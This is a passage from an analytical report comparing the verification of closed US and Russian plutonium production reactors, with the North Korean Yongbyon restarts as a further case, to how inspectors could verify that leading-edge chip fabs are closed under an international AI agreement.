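In the first year, up to six people could spend five days at a reactor, long enough to learn the layout and make a record for later visits. After that, up to four people could spend four days a year at each site. If "site" means a whole complex, as the panel appears to read it, Russian monitors had less than half a day for each of Hanford's nine reactors, and American monitors could spend at most 48 person-days a year on closed reactors at the three Russian complexes. The panel was struck by how little effort the two governments planned.

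Monitors who used seals or other equipment had to place them so that nobody could start the reactor without breaking a seal or setting off another device. A seal shows that someone has opened a valve or door but can't stop a determined person from opening it, so it is useful only if somebody comes back to check it.

In practice, the monitors of both countries chose at first not to use seals. They inspected the reactors by eye and took photographs to compare with what they found on later visits. They looked at four areas in particular:

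- the control room;
- the pipes that brought cooling water to the reactor;
- the pumps and other water lines;
- the room where operators discharged used fuel.

Inspectors later put seals at a few key points and checked them on the annual visits, while continuing the visual inspections. The early checks therefore used less equipment than the White House fact sheet had implied. They were probably good enough for a reactor with missing pumps or cut pipes, which the owner would have to replace before running it. For an intact reactor, photographs alone would be weaker evidence, because an operator could run it and then put everything back as it was.

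A monitor who found the seals unbroken and the pipework unchanged could conclude that the reactor had almost certainly not run since the last visit. Monitors learned nothing from the visit about reactors that were not on the list, and the owner could still start repairs the following week. Advance notice mattered less than it would at a running plant, because even with a few weeks' warning an operator could not mend a well-made seal without leaving traces.

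NNSA ran the US side of the monitoring with the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that carries out arms control inspections. The Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal year 2004, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, includes a target of one visit in the United States and three in Russia. Three would match the number of Russian complexes with closed reactors, although the figure may include visits to plutonium stores, which the agreement also covered.

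Neither government seems to have published a total, or any report of a broken seal or an unexplained change at a closed reactor. In 2008 the panel said only that the inspections had gone on "in the manner expected". The absence of reported problems is mildly reassuring, because a serious violation would probably have come out during the many arguments about the program's cost and delays. But outsiders cannot check the monitors' findings.

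### The Hanford visit of 1998

After monitors visited Hanford in 1998, DOE gave members of the delegation plaques, each holding a disabled control panel from a zone temperature monitor, which tracked temperatures in different parts of the reactor core. One recipient, Dan Fenstermacher of the State Department, later donated his to the National Museum of American Diplomacy. According to the museum, the reactor had been disabled since 1987, so it was probably N Reactor, the last Hanford reactor to run.

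The panel is a small example of what makes a reactor's closure convincing. Operators need to know how hot the core is, and some of the equipment that showed them this had been given away as a gift. Its removal alone would not have prevented a restart, because DOE could have built a new panel. A monitor's confidence would have come from how many such parts were missing, and how much time and visible work it would take to replace them all.

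### Why reactors are easy to check

A production reactor cannot run without fuel, cooling water and working controls, and monitors can inspect all three. A full load for one of the Siberian reactors was nearly 190,000 uranium slugs, which a factory would have to make and trucks or trains would have to deliver. The pumps and water pipes were large and fixed in place, so an owner who had removed them could not easily bring them back in secret.

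A running reactor also has to get rid of its heat, which at 1,600 megawatts means large flows of warm water, steam from cooling towers, or a heating system that serves a city. Even the reactors inside the mountain at Zheleznogorsk needed water from outside, and the two older ones discharged theirs into the Yenisei River. Satellites pass over often and can photograph steam and measure surface temperatures, so a government can suspect a restart without waiting for the annual visit. Satellites see only the outside, however, and the visits let inspectors examine the equipment up close.

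Other nuclear plants are harder to check than reactors. The panel expected closed reprocessing plants to need the most attention, because they handle material in bulk, much of it as liquid in tanks and pipes. Inspectors might seal the machinery that cuts up used fuel, put radiation detectors on the process lines, monitor stocks of the solvent that separates plutonium, or test for krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when fuel dissolves. Two or three of these measures would normally be enough. Old gaseous-diffusion enrichment plants used so much energy that satellites could probably detect them operating. For modern centrifuge plants, the panel relied more on disconnecting and sealing the power supplies and on visits to collect dust, which can contain traces of recently enriched uranium.

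The panel was designing checks for a proposed worldwide ban on making bomb material. For most closed plants, it thought it would be enough to disable key equipment, fit seals and send inspectors every one to three years. Visits might have to be somewhat more frequent if a plant still held more nuclear material than the IAEA considers sufficient for a simple bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. The panel expected the inspection burden at closed plants to be very low compared with running ones. Tariq Rauf of the IAEA made the same point in 2006, but added that how inspectors should check a closed plant depends on how ready it is to resume operating.

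### What became of the reactors

The owners' work on the closed reactors has made them steadily harder to restart, though its main purpose was to deal with radioactive waste rather than to satisfy foreign monitors. At Hanford, workers usually demolish the buildings around a reactor and enclose the core under a new steel roof, where it can sit for about 75 years while its radioactivity declines. DOE calls this cocooning. It had cocooned seven of the nine reactors by the end of 2022, and KW is due to follow. The B reactor, which made plutonium for the first nuclear test and the Nagasaki bomb, is now a museum where tourists can enter the control room.

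At Savannah River, DOE filled the lower parts of the P and R reactors with a kind of concrete and finished sealing them in 2011. It uses two of the remaining reactor buildings for storage. L holds used fuel from research reactors, and K, the reactor missing from the 1994 list, holds surplus plutonium. A closed plant can therefore stay in use for decades, and a monitor has to distinguish the new activity from preparations to restart.

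Russia is burying reactors where they stand. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a specialist center at Seversk developed a way to fill every cavity in a reactor with a mixture of natural clays. The center used this method on the I-2 reactor, and a government commission accepted the work as complete in 2015. The other four Seversk reactors were expected to take about five more years, and the schedule was later extended by a year. The state nuclear company Rosatom signed another contract with the center in 2021. Russia has also planned to bury reactors in place at Zheleznogorsk and Ozersk, but less is public about the three reactors at Zheleznogorsk and the five at Ozersk, the last of which stopped in 1990.

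These dates seem to conflict with the panel's 2008 statement that most of the closed American and Russian reactors had already been decommissioned. The panel may have been using "decommissioned" in the IAEA's sense. A reactor without pumps, pipes or controls can't make plutonium, even if its radioactive graphite is still in place. Under the 1997 agreement, monitoring of a reactor ends once both countries agree that its dismantling is irreversible. This is sensible because inspections are unnecessary once a reactor can't be restarted.

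### The Yongbyon restarts

Neither the United States nor Russia is known to have restarted a closed production reactor since they signed the 1997 agreement, but North Korea has twice restarted its production reactor at Yongbyon, a small graphite reactor that gives off about 25 megawatts of heat. North Korea stopped it in 1994 under an agreement with the United States. IAEA inspectors monitored it with seals and cameras, but the equipment stayed in place. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals, interfered with the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The reactor was running again about two months later, by the end of February 2003.

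North Korea shut down its Yongbyon reactor again in July 2007 after talks with five other countries. The IAEA photographed the plants as they stood, installed surveillance equipment, and put radiation monitors in the reactor and the reprocessing plant. Its inspectors could go anywhere in the closed plants. From November, American specialists supervised a further stage, called disablement, meant to slow a restart. American officials hoped that undoing this work would take about a year.

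| Plant at Yongbyon | Main disabling steps | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Workers cut cooling pipes, stripped and then blew up the cooling tower, and unloaded most of the fuel | North Korea arranged a new supply of cooling water from the river; the reactor was running by about September 2013 |
| Reprocessing plant | Workers cut some of the steam lines and removed drive mechanisms for handling and cutting fuel | North Korea announced in April 2009 that it was reprocessing again |
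| Fuel factory | Workers removed tanks, furnaces and lathes | North Korea installed centrifuges for enriching uranium in one of the buildings and showed them to American visitors in November 2010 |

The disabling work was never finished. North Korea suspended it for several weeks in 2008 during a dispute with Washington, and the control-rod drives, which operators use to start and stop the chain reaction, were still in place when North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009. Nine days after the inspectors left, North Korea announced that it had begun reprocessing the used fuel. If that was true, the disabling steps at the reprocessing plant had hardly delayed reprocessing.

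The reactor stood idle for longer, but apparently by choice. North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and satellite pictures showed steam at the site by the end of August. The restart therefore took about five months, though some of the work may have begun before the announcement. That is more than twice as long as in 2003, but well short of a year. North Korea had invited foreign television crews to film the demolition of the cooling tower, but the demolition turned out to be one of the easier steps to work around. Removing parts also caused less delay than it might have, because North Korea kept many of them on site.

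Verification worked at Yongbyon in the narrow sense that foreign governments learned of each restart quickly, from inspectors, satellites or North Korea itself. They could not reverse the restarts, and a longer restart time would have helped only if they had used it to apply effective pressure. North Korea also acted openly, so these episodes do not show how well the same methods would detect a restart the owner tried to hide.

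### Did the rivals close named plants and check them?

The record indicates that the United States and Russia closed named plants and that each could check the other's. They agreed on a list, let each other's officials into what had been some of the most secret sites in either country, and continued the visits for years at little cost. The reactors' size and heat made checking easier, as did the gradual loss of equipment through decommissioning.

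The inspections do not explain why the first 24 reactors closed. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the Seversk closures of 1990 to 1992 to a Russian-American agreement, but the first such agreement dates from 1994. NNSA's *Russian Weapons-Grade Plutonium Reactor Shut Down Ahead of Schedule* (2008) describes the closure at Seversk in April 2008 as the first of its kind in over 15 years. It is also unclear whether the inspections kept the other reactors closed. Both countries had more plutonium than they needed, and restarting an old reactor would have been expensive even without inspections. The monitoring gave each government good evidence of what the other was doing, but it never had to stop a government that wanted to restart its reactors.

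## What it would take to verify that a fab is closed

An agreement to close fabs would have to specify what state the plants must be in, because that determines what inspectors can check and how often they need to come back. A chipmaker that stopped production but left every machine switched on could restart within days, while one that cut up its machines for scrap would need years to buy new equipment.

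### Five states of a closed fab

| State of the fab | Evidence an inspector could collect | Time before the fab can process wafers | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, with tools powered | No wafers in the machines; machine logs; gas consumption | Days | Small |
| Powered down | Electricity meters; stopped ventilation; drained pipes | One to three months, probably more after a long closure | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars |
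| Key tools disabled | Missing parts; unbroken seals | Weeks if the owner has spare parts, a year or more if not | The parts and the toolmaker's engineers |
| Tools removed | Empty floor; serial numbers of the machines in storage | About a year if the stored machines are sound | Moving, reinstalling and recalibrating hundreds of machines |
| Tools destroyed | Witnessed destruction; the scrap itself | Several years | Billions of dollars per fab |

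Accidents and power cuts at working fabs provide some evidence for the figure for powered-down plants. The other figures are rough estimates, because nobody is known to have closed a leading-edge fab under inspection. Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona is a partial guide to how long it takes to equip an empty building. Intel finished the shell in about 2013 and left it without tools. It announced in 2017 that it would equip the building, and production began in 2020.

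The time in the table is only part of the restart time, because a wafer then spends roughly three months in the fab before it carries finished chips. A chipmaker can rush a small batch through in perhaps half that time, but not a whole fab's output. An owner could avoid much of this delay by storing half-finished wafers before the closure and completing them after the restart, so inspectors would want the owner to remove or destroy all unfinished wafers. Used fuel left in a reactor's ponds poses a similar problem, because the owner can reprocess it without running the reactor.

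### How long real fabs took to restart

Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, is the best example of a planned stoppage. During a winter storm in February 2021, the city's utility warned of blackouts, and Samsung stopped the plant on 16 February before losing power. The market research firm TrendForce, in an analysis carried in EMSNow's *Blackouts Affecting Samsung’s Texas-Based Line S2 Fab*, called the shutdown planned rather than accidental. Clarke reported in *Qualcomm, Tesla, Renesas hit by Samsung’s Texan winter* that Samsung appeared to have parked its half-finished wafers successfully.

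Even so, four days without power disrupted production for about five weeks. Power returned on 20 February, and a day later TrendForce expected the plant to need at least one more week to restart, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung's US Austin Factory Restart to Take at Least One More Week*. KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze* quotes a Samsung spokesperson as saying on 30 March that operations had been "close to normal levels as of last week". Data Center Dynamics put the loss at $270 million to $360 million and the number of wafers affected at 71,000, a count that may include wafers Samsung never started.

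The storm also hit NXP, a Dutch chipmaker with two plants in Austin. NXP lost all its utilities at once, so it had to shut both plants completely and evacuate everyone except a small team looking after the buildings. It had not had to do this in more than 30 years of operating there, and restarting took several weeks.

A much shorter power cut did comparable damage in Japan. On 15 June 2019, the Yokkaichi complex, where Toshiba Memory and Western Digital made flash memory, lost power without warning for 13 minutes. The cut affected both the building systems and the production machines, according to a Western Digital press release carried by StorageNewsletter, *Power Outage Impacted Yokkaichi Fab Flash Operations of Western Digital/Toshiba* (2019). *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* (I-Connect007, 2019) reported that it hit all five fabs on the site and that some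 were still not back to normal two weeks later. Toshiba aimed to recover by mid-July, according to *Six exabytes of Flash destroyed by brief blackout* (techpartner.news), but Shilov (2019), in *Western Digital*, dates the recovery of nearly all the lines to the end of July, more than six weeks after the outage. Damage to wafers and tools cost Western Digital alone up to $339 million.

Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the chips in cars, had to replace machines as well as restart them after a fire at its Naka factory. The fire started in plating equipment on 19 March 2021 and burned for five and a half hours. Data Center Dynamics reports that it burned only about 5 percent of the clean room, but it destroyed or damaged 23 machines and part of the water supply and air conditioning. Smoke and soot caused problems well beyond the burned area. SemiMedia (2021) reported that about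 1,600 people worked on the restoration, cleaning under the floor and above the ceiling and replacing the air filters.

Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021) reported that the clean room at its Naka fab was running again from 9 April, three weeks after the fire. Production resumed on 17 April, but at just under 10 percent of normal capacity, according to Evertiq's *Renesas' Naka fab to return to 100% by the end of May*. The company missed that end-of-May target because the last replacement machines arrived only on 27 May. Output returned to its pre-fire level on the evening of 24 June, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021). Recovery took 97 days, even though the whole car industry was waiting for the chips and every supplier was presumably keen to help.

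These cases probably overstate how long it would take to restart a fab that its owner closed carefully and recently. Samsung had only hours or days to prepare, and Toshiba had no warning. With a few weeks' notice, a chipmaker can finish or remove the wafers, flush the chemical lines, fill the machines with dry nitrogen, and cool the sensitive parts slowly. An owner planning to cheat would also take good care of the machines.

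These cases probably understate how long a restart would take after a long closure. Samsung in Austin, Toshiba in Yokkaichi and Renesas in Naka all still had their staff and supplier contracts. After two or three years, many engineers would have found other jobs, pumps and seals would have deteriorated, and toolmakers might no longer stock the parts. The three fabs also used older processes than those for AI accelerators, and a leading-edge process is harder to bring back to an acceptable yield (the share of chips that work). Any estimate of how fast a leading-edge fab could restart after several years is therefore largely guesswork.

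### How often inspectors would have to visit

North Korea took about two months to restart a reactor in 2003, and a powered-down fab would need about as long before it could process wafers. Yearly visits were adequate for American and Russian reactors but would be far too infrequent for fabs that still had their tools.

Suppose inspectors visit a closed fab once a year, and its owner begins preparing for a restart the day after a visit. If the preparations take two months and the first wafers take three more, the fab could deliver finished wafers for seven months before the next visit. At 20,000 wafers a month and sixty large processors per wafer, it could produce 8.4 million processors in that time. Suppose defects, and accelerator designs that use two processors each, reduce the number of accelerators to a third of that. The owner could still build 2.8 million accelerators, if it could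 also get the memory and packaging.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A single undetected restart could therefore add about 14 percent to that stock, whereas a year of cheating with one of the large Siberian reactors would have added about 0.2 percent to Russia's plutonium.

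A wafer spends three months in the fab, so if inspectors removed all the half-finished wafers and then visited every three months, they would find preparations for a restart, or a fab full of unfinished wafers, before the owner had any significant number of new chips. Cameras and meters that report daily would give earlier warning. A fab without its tools would need far fewer visits, perhaps one a year, because nobody could install hundreds of large machines and get them working between visits.

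### What inspectors could measure

Proposals mention electricity use more often than any other measurement. TSMC used about 25 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of roughly 2,800 megawatts across all its sites. That is consistent with each large fab drawing 100 to a few hundred megawatts. A meter on the grid connection would easily detect that a fab had powered down, because demand would fall to the small amount needed for lighting and safety systems.

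The electricity meter would be much less useful for a fab that was idle with its tools on. Fans, chillers and pumps often account for around half of a fab's electricity, and they must keep running to keep the clean room clean. Many production machines also use nearly as much power when idle as when working. An idle fab might therefore draw most of its normal load, and its owner could attribute the drop to maintenance or a mild winter. Satellite measurements of heat have the same weakness, since nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. A fab also gives off less heat than a 1,600-megawatt reactor, so the signal is weaker.

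Water use is somewhat better evidence. Fabs rinse wafers with ultrapure water, and a large plant can take in tens of thousands of tons of water a day. An idle fab keeps water moving through its pipes to prevent bacteria from growing, but it recirculates most of it, so fresh water intake and waste water discharge should fall sharply when production stops. Sensors in the drains could also detect acids and dissolved metals from etching and polishing.

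Process gases are better evidence still. A fab consumes gases such as silane, which deposits silicon films, and nitrogen trifluoride, which cleans the chambers afterwards, mainly when it is processing wafers. Only a few companies supply these gases at the required purity, and they keep delivery records. An owner could stockpile the gases before the closure, so inspectors would need to seal or remove the cylinders. Nitrogen deliveries are weak evidence because fabs use nitrogen all the time to keep air and moisture out of machines.

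The number of people needed to restart a fab would be hard to conceal. A running fab employs perhaps a few thousand, many of them engineers and technicians rather than operators, because overhead robots carry the wafers. A closed one needs only guards and a small maintenance crew. The Naka restoration involved 1,600 people, which suggests how busy a site becomes when its owner wants it back quickly. Inspectors could count cars and badges, and interview staff who had moved elsewhere.

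Deliveries of wafers would be easy to miss. A blank 300-millimeter wafer weighs about 130 grams, so 20,000 weigh about 2.5 tons and would fit in a few trucks. By comparison, the Siberian reactors each consumed about 1,000 tons of uranium a year. Inspectors at a fab's gate would have to open or scan ordinary-looking vehicles, but a supposedly closed plant would have few legitimate deliveries to search.

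The best records for verifying that a fab is closed may belong to the toolmakers. Lithography machines log their operation, and the companies that service them have records of parts shipped and engineers' visits. A closed fab would need no new light-source parts, etching-chamber liners or polishing pads. These records would be hard for the fab's owner to falsify alone, because a company in another country would hold its own copies. They would be less independent where the toolmaker and the fab were under the same government, as is increasingly the case in China.

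### The EUV machine as the sealed control

Sealing each of a fab's EUV lithography machines would be the nearest equivalent to sealing a closed reactor. A leading-edge fab cannot work without these machines, and there are few enough to list by serial number. ASML has sold roughly 300 in all, and recently about 40 to 50 a year. Each is about the size of a city bus and costs more than $200 million, according to insideHPC's (2024) summary of a Bloomberg report. The newest type costs nearly twice as much.

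Replacing the EUV machines in a fab that had a dozen of them would take more than $2.4 billion, even at the 2024 price. If all the EUV machines in the world were destroyed, ASML would need about six years to replace them at its recent pace, assuming the agreement let ASML stay in business. If an agreement closed fabs but let ASML stockpile new machines, fabs could restart much sooner than it seemed.

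The simplest place for a seal would be the opening through which wafers or masks enter the machine. An inspector could check the seal without looking inside, and the machine could not print a wafer while the opening was sealed. For a stronger guarantee, ASML engineers could remove a part that is slow to replace and put it in storage under joint control. The projection mirrors, which Zeiss makes to extreme precision, would be a better choice than the mirrors in the light source, which wear out and for which fabs may keep spares. However, removing the projection mirrors might damage the machine or require months of realignment. The removed parts should be stored off site, because North Korea kept equipment removed from its Yongbyon plant on site and began reinstalling it in 2008.

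Sealing the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines would not close the whole fab, because it also has many older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses only the older machines, so to close its fabs inspectors would have to seal those, which are far more numerous, or the main power supply. A treaty that relied only on EUV seals would shut down leading-edge production in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States but hardly affect China's, and Washington would not accept that.

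ASML may be able to disable its machines remotely. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that American officials were worried about what would happen to TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan. In the Bangkok Post's version of the story, two people said that the Dutch government had asked ASML about the threat and that the company had reassured officials it could disable the machines remotely. TNW (2024) reported that ASML might do this through the software updates that the machines need during maintenance. ASML declined to comment to TNW. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had said only that an invasion would make TSMC's factory inoperable, which could be true without a remote switch.

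The reports that ASML can shut off its chipmaking machines remotely are plausible, but they are secondhand and concern a wartime emergency. Nobody has published how the shut-off works, how long a machine would stay disabled, or whether an owner with skilled engineers could override it. A remote shut-off would also not be enough to verify a closure, because a foreign government would still want evidence that ASML had used it and that nobody had undone it. China would have particular reason to doubt a shut-off controlled by a Dutch company on friendly terms with Washington.

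ASML's control over servicing may be more useful. According to Evertiq's *ASML*, the machines need many technicians and would stop working without them. An agreement could require ASML to withdraw its engineers from closed fabs, stop supplying them with parts, and let inspectors read its service records. These measures would not depend on secret software. But a machine might run for weeks or months without ASML's help, and a large chipmaker's own staff have learned much of the work.

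### What the existing proposals would check

Nearly all published proposals assume that fabs keep running, so they would monitor the fabs' output. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests counting the chips on the production lines at high-end fabs to build a directory of each chip's owner. It says fewer than two dozen plants can make chips at 14 nanometers or below, and notes that wafers would need secure transport afterwards because the plants that finish them are less concentrated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add a registry in which fabs report their output, specifications and sales, and would trace the tools and components needed to make chips.

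Other proposals would check whether the chips have permitted designs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors take samples, possibly midway through production, to confirm that the chips contain agreed control features. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would enlist fabs and chip-design software companies, and have independent laboratories take finished chips apart to see whether they exceed agreed performance limits. These checks would be useful at a converted fab but not at a closed one, which makes no chips to sample.

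*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) is mostly about finding chips and checking how data centers use them. It estimates that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips and that tracking components such as EUV machines could probably prevent secret production for years. It also notes that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. This is encouraging for verifying that a fab is closed, since an inspector can establish a good deal by checking the equipment on site against a list of serial numbers.

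*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and others, proposes six largely independent layers of evidence, including devices attached to AI chips, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They are meant to confirm that declared computing is legitimate and that no large amount of computing is undeclared. Some of the layers would transfer easily to verifying that fabs are closed, though that is not the paper's purpose. Interviews and whistleblower programs might be more effective at a closed fab than at a data center, because restarting a fab would involve so many people.

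Baker's earlier review of nuclear verification comes closer. It outlines measures for fabs, including an inventory of chipmaking machines, searches for undeclared ones, checks of the building against its declared design, and continuous monitoring of everything that passes through the gates. Baker presents them as a hypothetical system for fabs that are still operating and does not recommend them as policy. But an inspector could use most of them to check that a closed fab's tools were still sealed, or had been removed and not brought back.

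Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements shows how little attention fab closure gets. Six include tracking chip production, three include inspecting fabs, and two include capping output, but the comparison has no category for closing fabs. They treat a halt in chip production as the fallback if tracking fails, and think it feasible because there are so few fabs, packaging plants and suppliers. They do not say how anyone would confirm the halt.

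The fullest treatment of closure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provides for a monitored fab to be decommissioned or repurposed. The treaty's technical body would oversee the process and, if satisfied, end the monitoring. The 1997 agreement has a similar rule for dismantled reactors. However, MIRI's draft does not say which machines must be removed, what should happen to them, or what would satisfy the technical body.

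The draft's rules on unwanted AI chips are stricter and could be adapted for fab tools. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and owners may not destroy chips without oversight or salvage parts without permission. A similar rule for EUV machines would stop an owner from declaring one scrap and secretly keeping the optics. The draft also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which governments declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. Those plants are a better precedent than the reactors for destroying equipment, because the treaty required their destruction, whereas destruction at the reactors was a by-product of cleaning up waste.

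MIRI's researchers chose not to require general closure in their draft agreement because they believe inspectors can track chips and monitor their use, and because they want existing AI services to continue. They acknowledge that if countries decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain, a government that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build what it needed, whereas under their plan the hardware would still be there. The draft would also allow a limit on yearly chip production so that no country could build up a large reserve of manufacturing capacity.

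*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three of the same authors, is more optimistic about closure. It rates the technology for verifiably shutting down fabs "High", meaning that there are no technological hurdles, but inspection of running fabs only "Medium". It also outlines a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which it says rival states could verify "with ease" because fabs are so large, expensive and fragile.

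The ranking is surely right, but "with ease" is too strong. Satellite images and electricity data, the two methods named, should show that a fab has powered down and would catch most attempts to restart it. They could not reliably distinguish a running fab from an idle one with its tools on. The rating also covers only technology, and the reactor negotiations stalled over money and access long before any problems with seals arose.

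Work from 2026 has not filled the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, including of fabs, as deployable now, but warns that it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. These limits would be less of a problem for a few dozen closed fabs than for thousands of data centers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Barnett also suggests that, as a last resort, countries could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. They could do the same with fabs, and a fab with its power cut would be easier to check than racks of chips that someone could carry away.

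Inspectors would also have to guard against fraud. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the indictment of three men connected to the server maker Super Micro, who were charged with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. During an on-site inspection, one of them allegedly impersonated an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The paper recommends that companies submit their representatives' names and credentials in advance, and that inspectors work from records of which serial numbers should be there. At a closed fab, inspectors would use ASML's sales records. Faking an EUV machine, which is the size of a bus, would be much harder than faking a few racks of servers, especially with an ASML engineer present.

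### Trade secrets

Chipmakers would object that inspections expose their most valuable knowledge. A competitor could learn from the choice and arrangement of machines in a fab, the recipes stored on them, and the masks, which contain customers' designs. Baker warns that inspecting chipmaking machines directly could be technically harder and raise stronger security concerns than inspecting finished chips. TSMC would be especially reluctant to admit Chinese officials, and SMIC to admit Americans. Chipmakers would still want to protect these secrets during a temporary closure, because they would need them when production resumed.

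Managed access, a practice best known from the Chemical Weapons Convention, is the standard way to protect a site's secrets during an inspection. The owner may cover equipment, switch off screens, remove papers and restrict inspectors to certain rooms, but must answer their legitimate questions in some other way. Inspectors checking whether a fab's machines have run do not need to know what the machines were making.

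Managed access should work much better in a closed fab than in a running one, because the owner can remove the masks and erase the recipes before inspectors arrive. Even if the tools are covered, inspectors can check the seals, the serial numbers, and whether the cables and pipes are connected. If the tools have been removed, there is hardly anything left to hide. Removing them is therefore the form of closure that is most reassuring to a rival and least intrusive to verify, though it is also the most expensive for the owner.

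Governments have also verified closures from outside the building. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the perimeter and gates of designated former missile plants for up to 13 years. They could weigh vehicles leaving the plant and sometimes X-ray them, but according to MIRI's draft, they could not go inside the trucks or the plants. This worked because a missile is too big to hide in a small vehicle. Gate monitoring at a fab would be better at detecting machines coming back than chips going out, because an EUV machine travels in dozens of large crates, while a box of wafers could be hidden in a small vehicle.

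Toolmakers could reduce the problem further. ASML's engineers already work inside customers' fabs under confidentiality agreements, and they could tell inspectors whether each machine was sealed and idle, and nothing else. This would resemble the 1995 confidentiality agreement between the American and Russian laboratories, but both sides would have to trust ASML or send their own technicians with its engineers.

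Each restriction under managed access also leaves the inspector with a little more doubt, because a cover that hides a process recipe can hide a missing seal. MIRI's draft agreement would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, but it acknowledges that the agreement could suffer if some countries thought this unfair. Fabs that make military chips would be the hardest cases. Whether governments would accept any of this depends on how much they want the closure, as it did with access to Russia's running reactors.

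### How fabs compare with reactors

| | Production reactors | Leading-edge fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 27 in two countries | About 20, but more or fewer depending on the definition |
| Signal visible from outside | Up to 1,600 MW of heat, only when running | One to a few hundred MW, much of it even when idle |
| Essential supplies | Hundreds of tons of uranium a year, and cooling water | A few tons of wafers a month, special gases, spare parts |
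| Best place for a seal | Controls, cooling pipes and fuel-discharge equipment | EUV machines; older lithography machines where there is no EUV |
| Who could replace disabled equipment | The owner's own industry | Mainly foreign toolmakers, especially ASML |
| Restart with equipment in place | About two months at Yongbyon in 2003 | One to three months after short stoppages, plus up to three for the first new chips |
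| Suitable frequency of visits | Once a year | Every three months, with continuous sensors, until the tools are gone |
| Main obstacle to access | Military secrecy | Trade secrets, and military secrecy at some plants |
| Experience of mutual inspection | Decades | None |

The premise that leading-edge fabs are few, large and hard to hide holds for closure as of 2026, if the treaty names the plants. The number of fabs depends on the definition. MIRI's draft says perhaps only two or three plants support the TSMC process behind most AI chips, while *Technical Requirements* refers to dozens of highly advanced fabs. Even the larger number is manageable, since the United States and Russia checked 24 closed reactors with a handful of people, but undeclared plants are a separate problem.

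The claim that inspectors could verify a fab's closure much as they verified a reactor's is well supported for fabs that have powered down, and better supported for those that have lost their lithography machines. Inspectors could again use seals, photographs, serial numbers and regular visits. Because fabs depend on ASML, they would even be harder to restart than reactors, at least in countries that had not learned to make their own tools. The claim is weak for a fab that sits idle with its tools running, because the owner could resume work within days and outside measurements might not reveal it. An agreement should not count such a fab as closed. For the others, inspectors would need to visit more often than they did the reactors, and governments would have to let rivals' inspectors into private companies' most valuable buildings.

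## Conversion: keeping the plant running but changing what it makes

Conversion lets a plant keep running without making the restricted product. Dmitriev (1998), of the Russian nuclear regulator GAN, defined it in *Conversion of the Russian Plutonium Production Reactors* as the changes to structure and fuel that would let the Siberian reactors keep producing heat and electricity without making weapon-grade plutonium. He also wanted them to make as little other plutonium as possible.

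A government judging a rival's conversion would want to know how far the restricted output falls and how hard the change is to undo. At Hanford's N reactor, which made both electricity and plutonium, conversion stopped weapon-grade output but was easy to reverse. *Summary of Near-Term Options for Russian Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Newman, Gesh, Love and colleagues, 1994) reports that when the United States needed less weapon-grade plutonium, the operators left the fuel in longer and ran the reactor only for power for about ten years. The reactor itself had not changed, and it went back to making weapon-grade plutonium in the early 1980s, when the government wanted more warheads.

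### How core conversion would have worked

Engineers at Seversk began studying conversion in 1988, and in 1992 the Kurchatov Institute raised it with DOE's Pacific Northwest laboratory. American officials were reluctant at first because the reactors had no containment building or emergency cooling system, and converting them would make the United States partly responsible for keeping them running. In November 1993 GAN's chairman urged Washington to support permanent shutdown instead. Perry adds that some officials feared conversion would make it less urgent to find replacement power. The officials changed their minds because the price of conversion was low.

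The idea was to remove most of the uranium-238, which made up nearly all of the old fuel. The new fuel would be particles of enriched uranium dioxide in aluminum. At 90 percent enrichment, only a tenth of the uranium would be uranium-238, and the reactors would need far less uranium. Perry gives an estimate of three tons a year for all three reactors, compared with the roughly 3,000 tons of natural uranium they had used. The uranium-238 going in would fall from almost 3,000 tons a year to about 0.3 tons.

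Plutonium output would fall by much less than that, because the new fuel would stay in the reactor longer and each remaining atom of uranium-238 would be more likely to capture a neutron. Perry estimates that output would fall by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. From GAO's upper figure of 1.2 tons a year, a 10- to 100-fold cut would leave 12 to 120 kilograms a year. The plutonium would also contain a lot of plutonium-240, and the new fuel would be durable enough to store, so Russia would not need to reprocess it.

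Core conversion looks less impressive when judged by how easily it could be reversed. The new fuel pieces in the Kurchatov design were exactly the same size as the old slugs, so the old slugs would presumably still have fitted. An operator could have returned to making weapon-grade plutonium by replacing the new fuel with natural uranium. Foreign monitors would have been the main protection against this.

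### The missing neutron absorber

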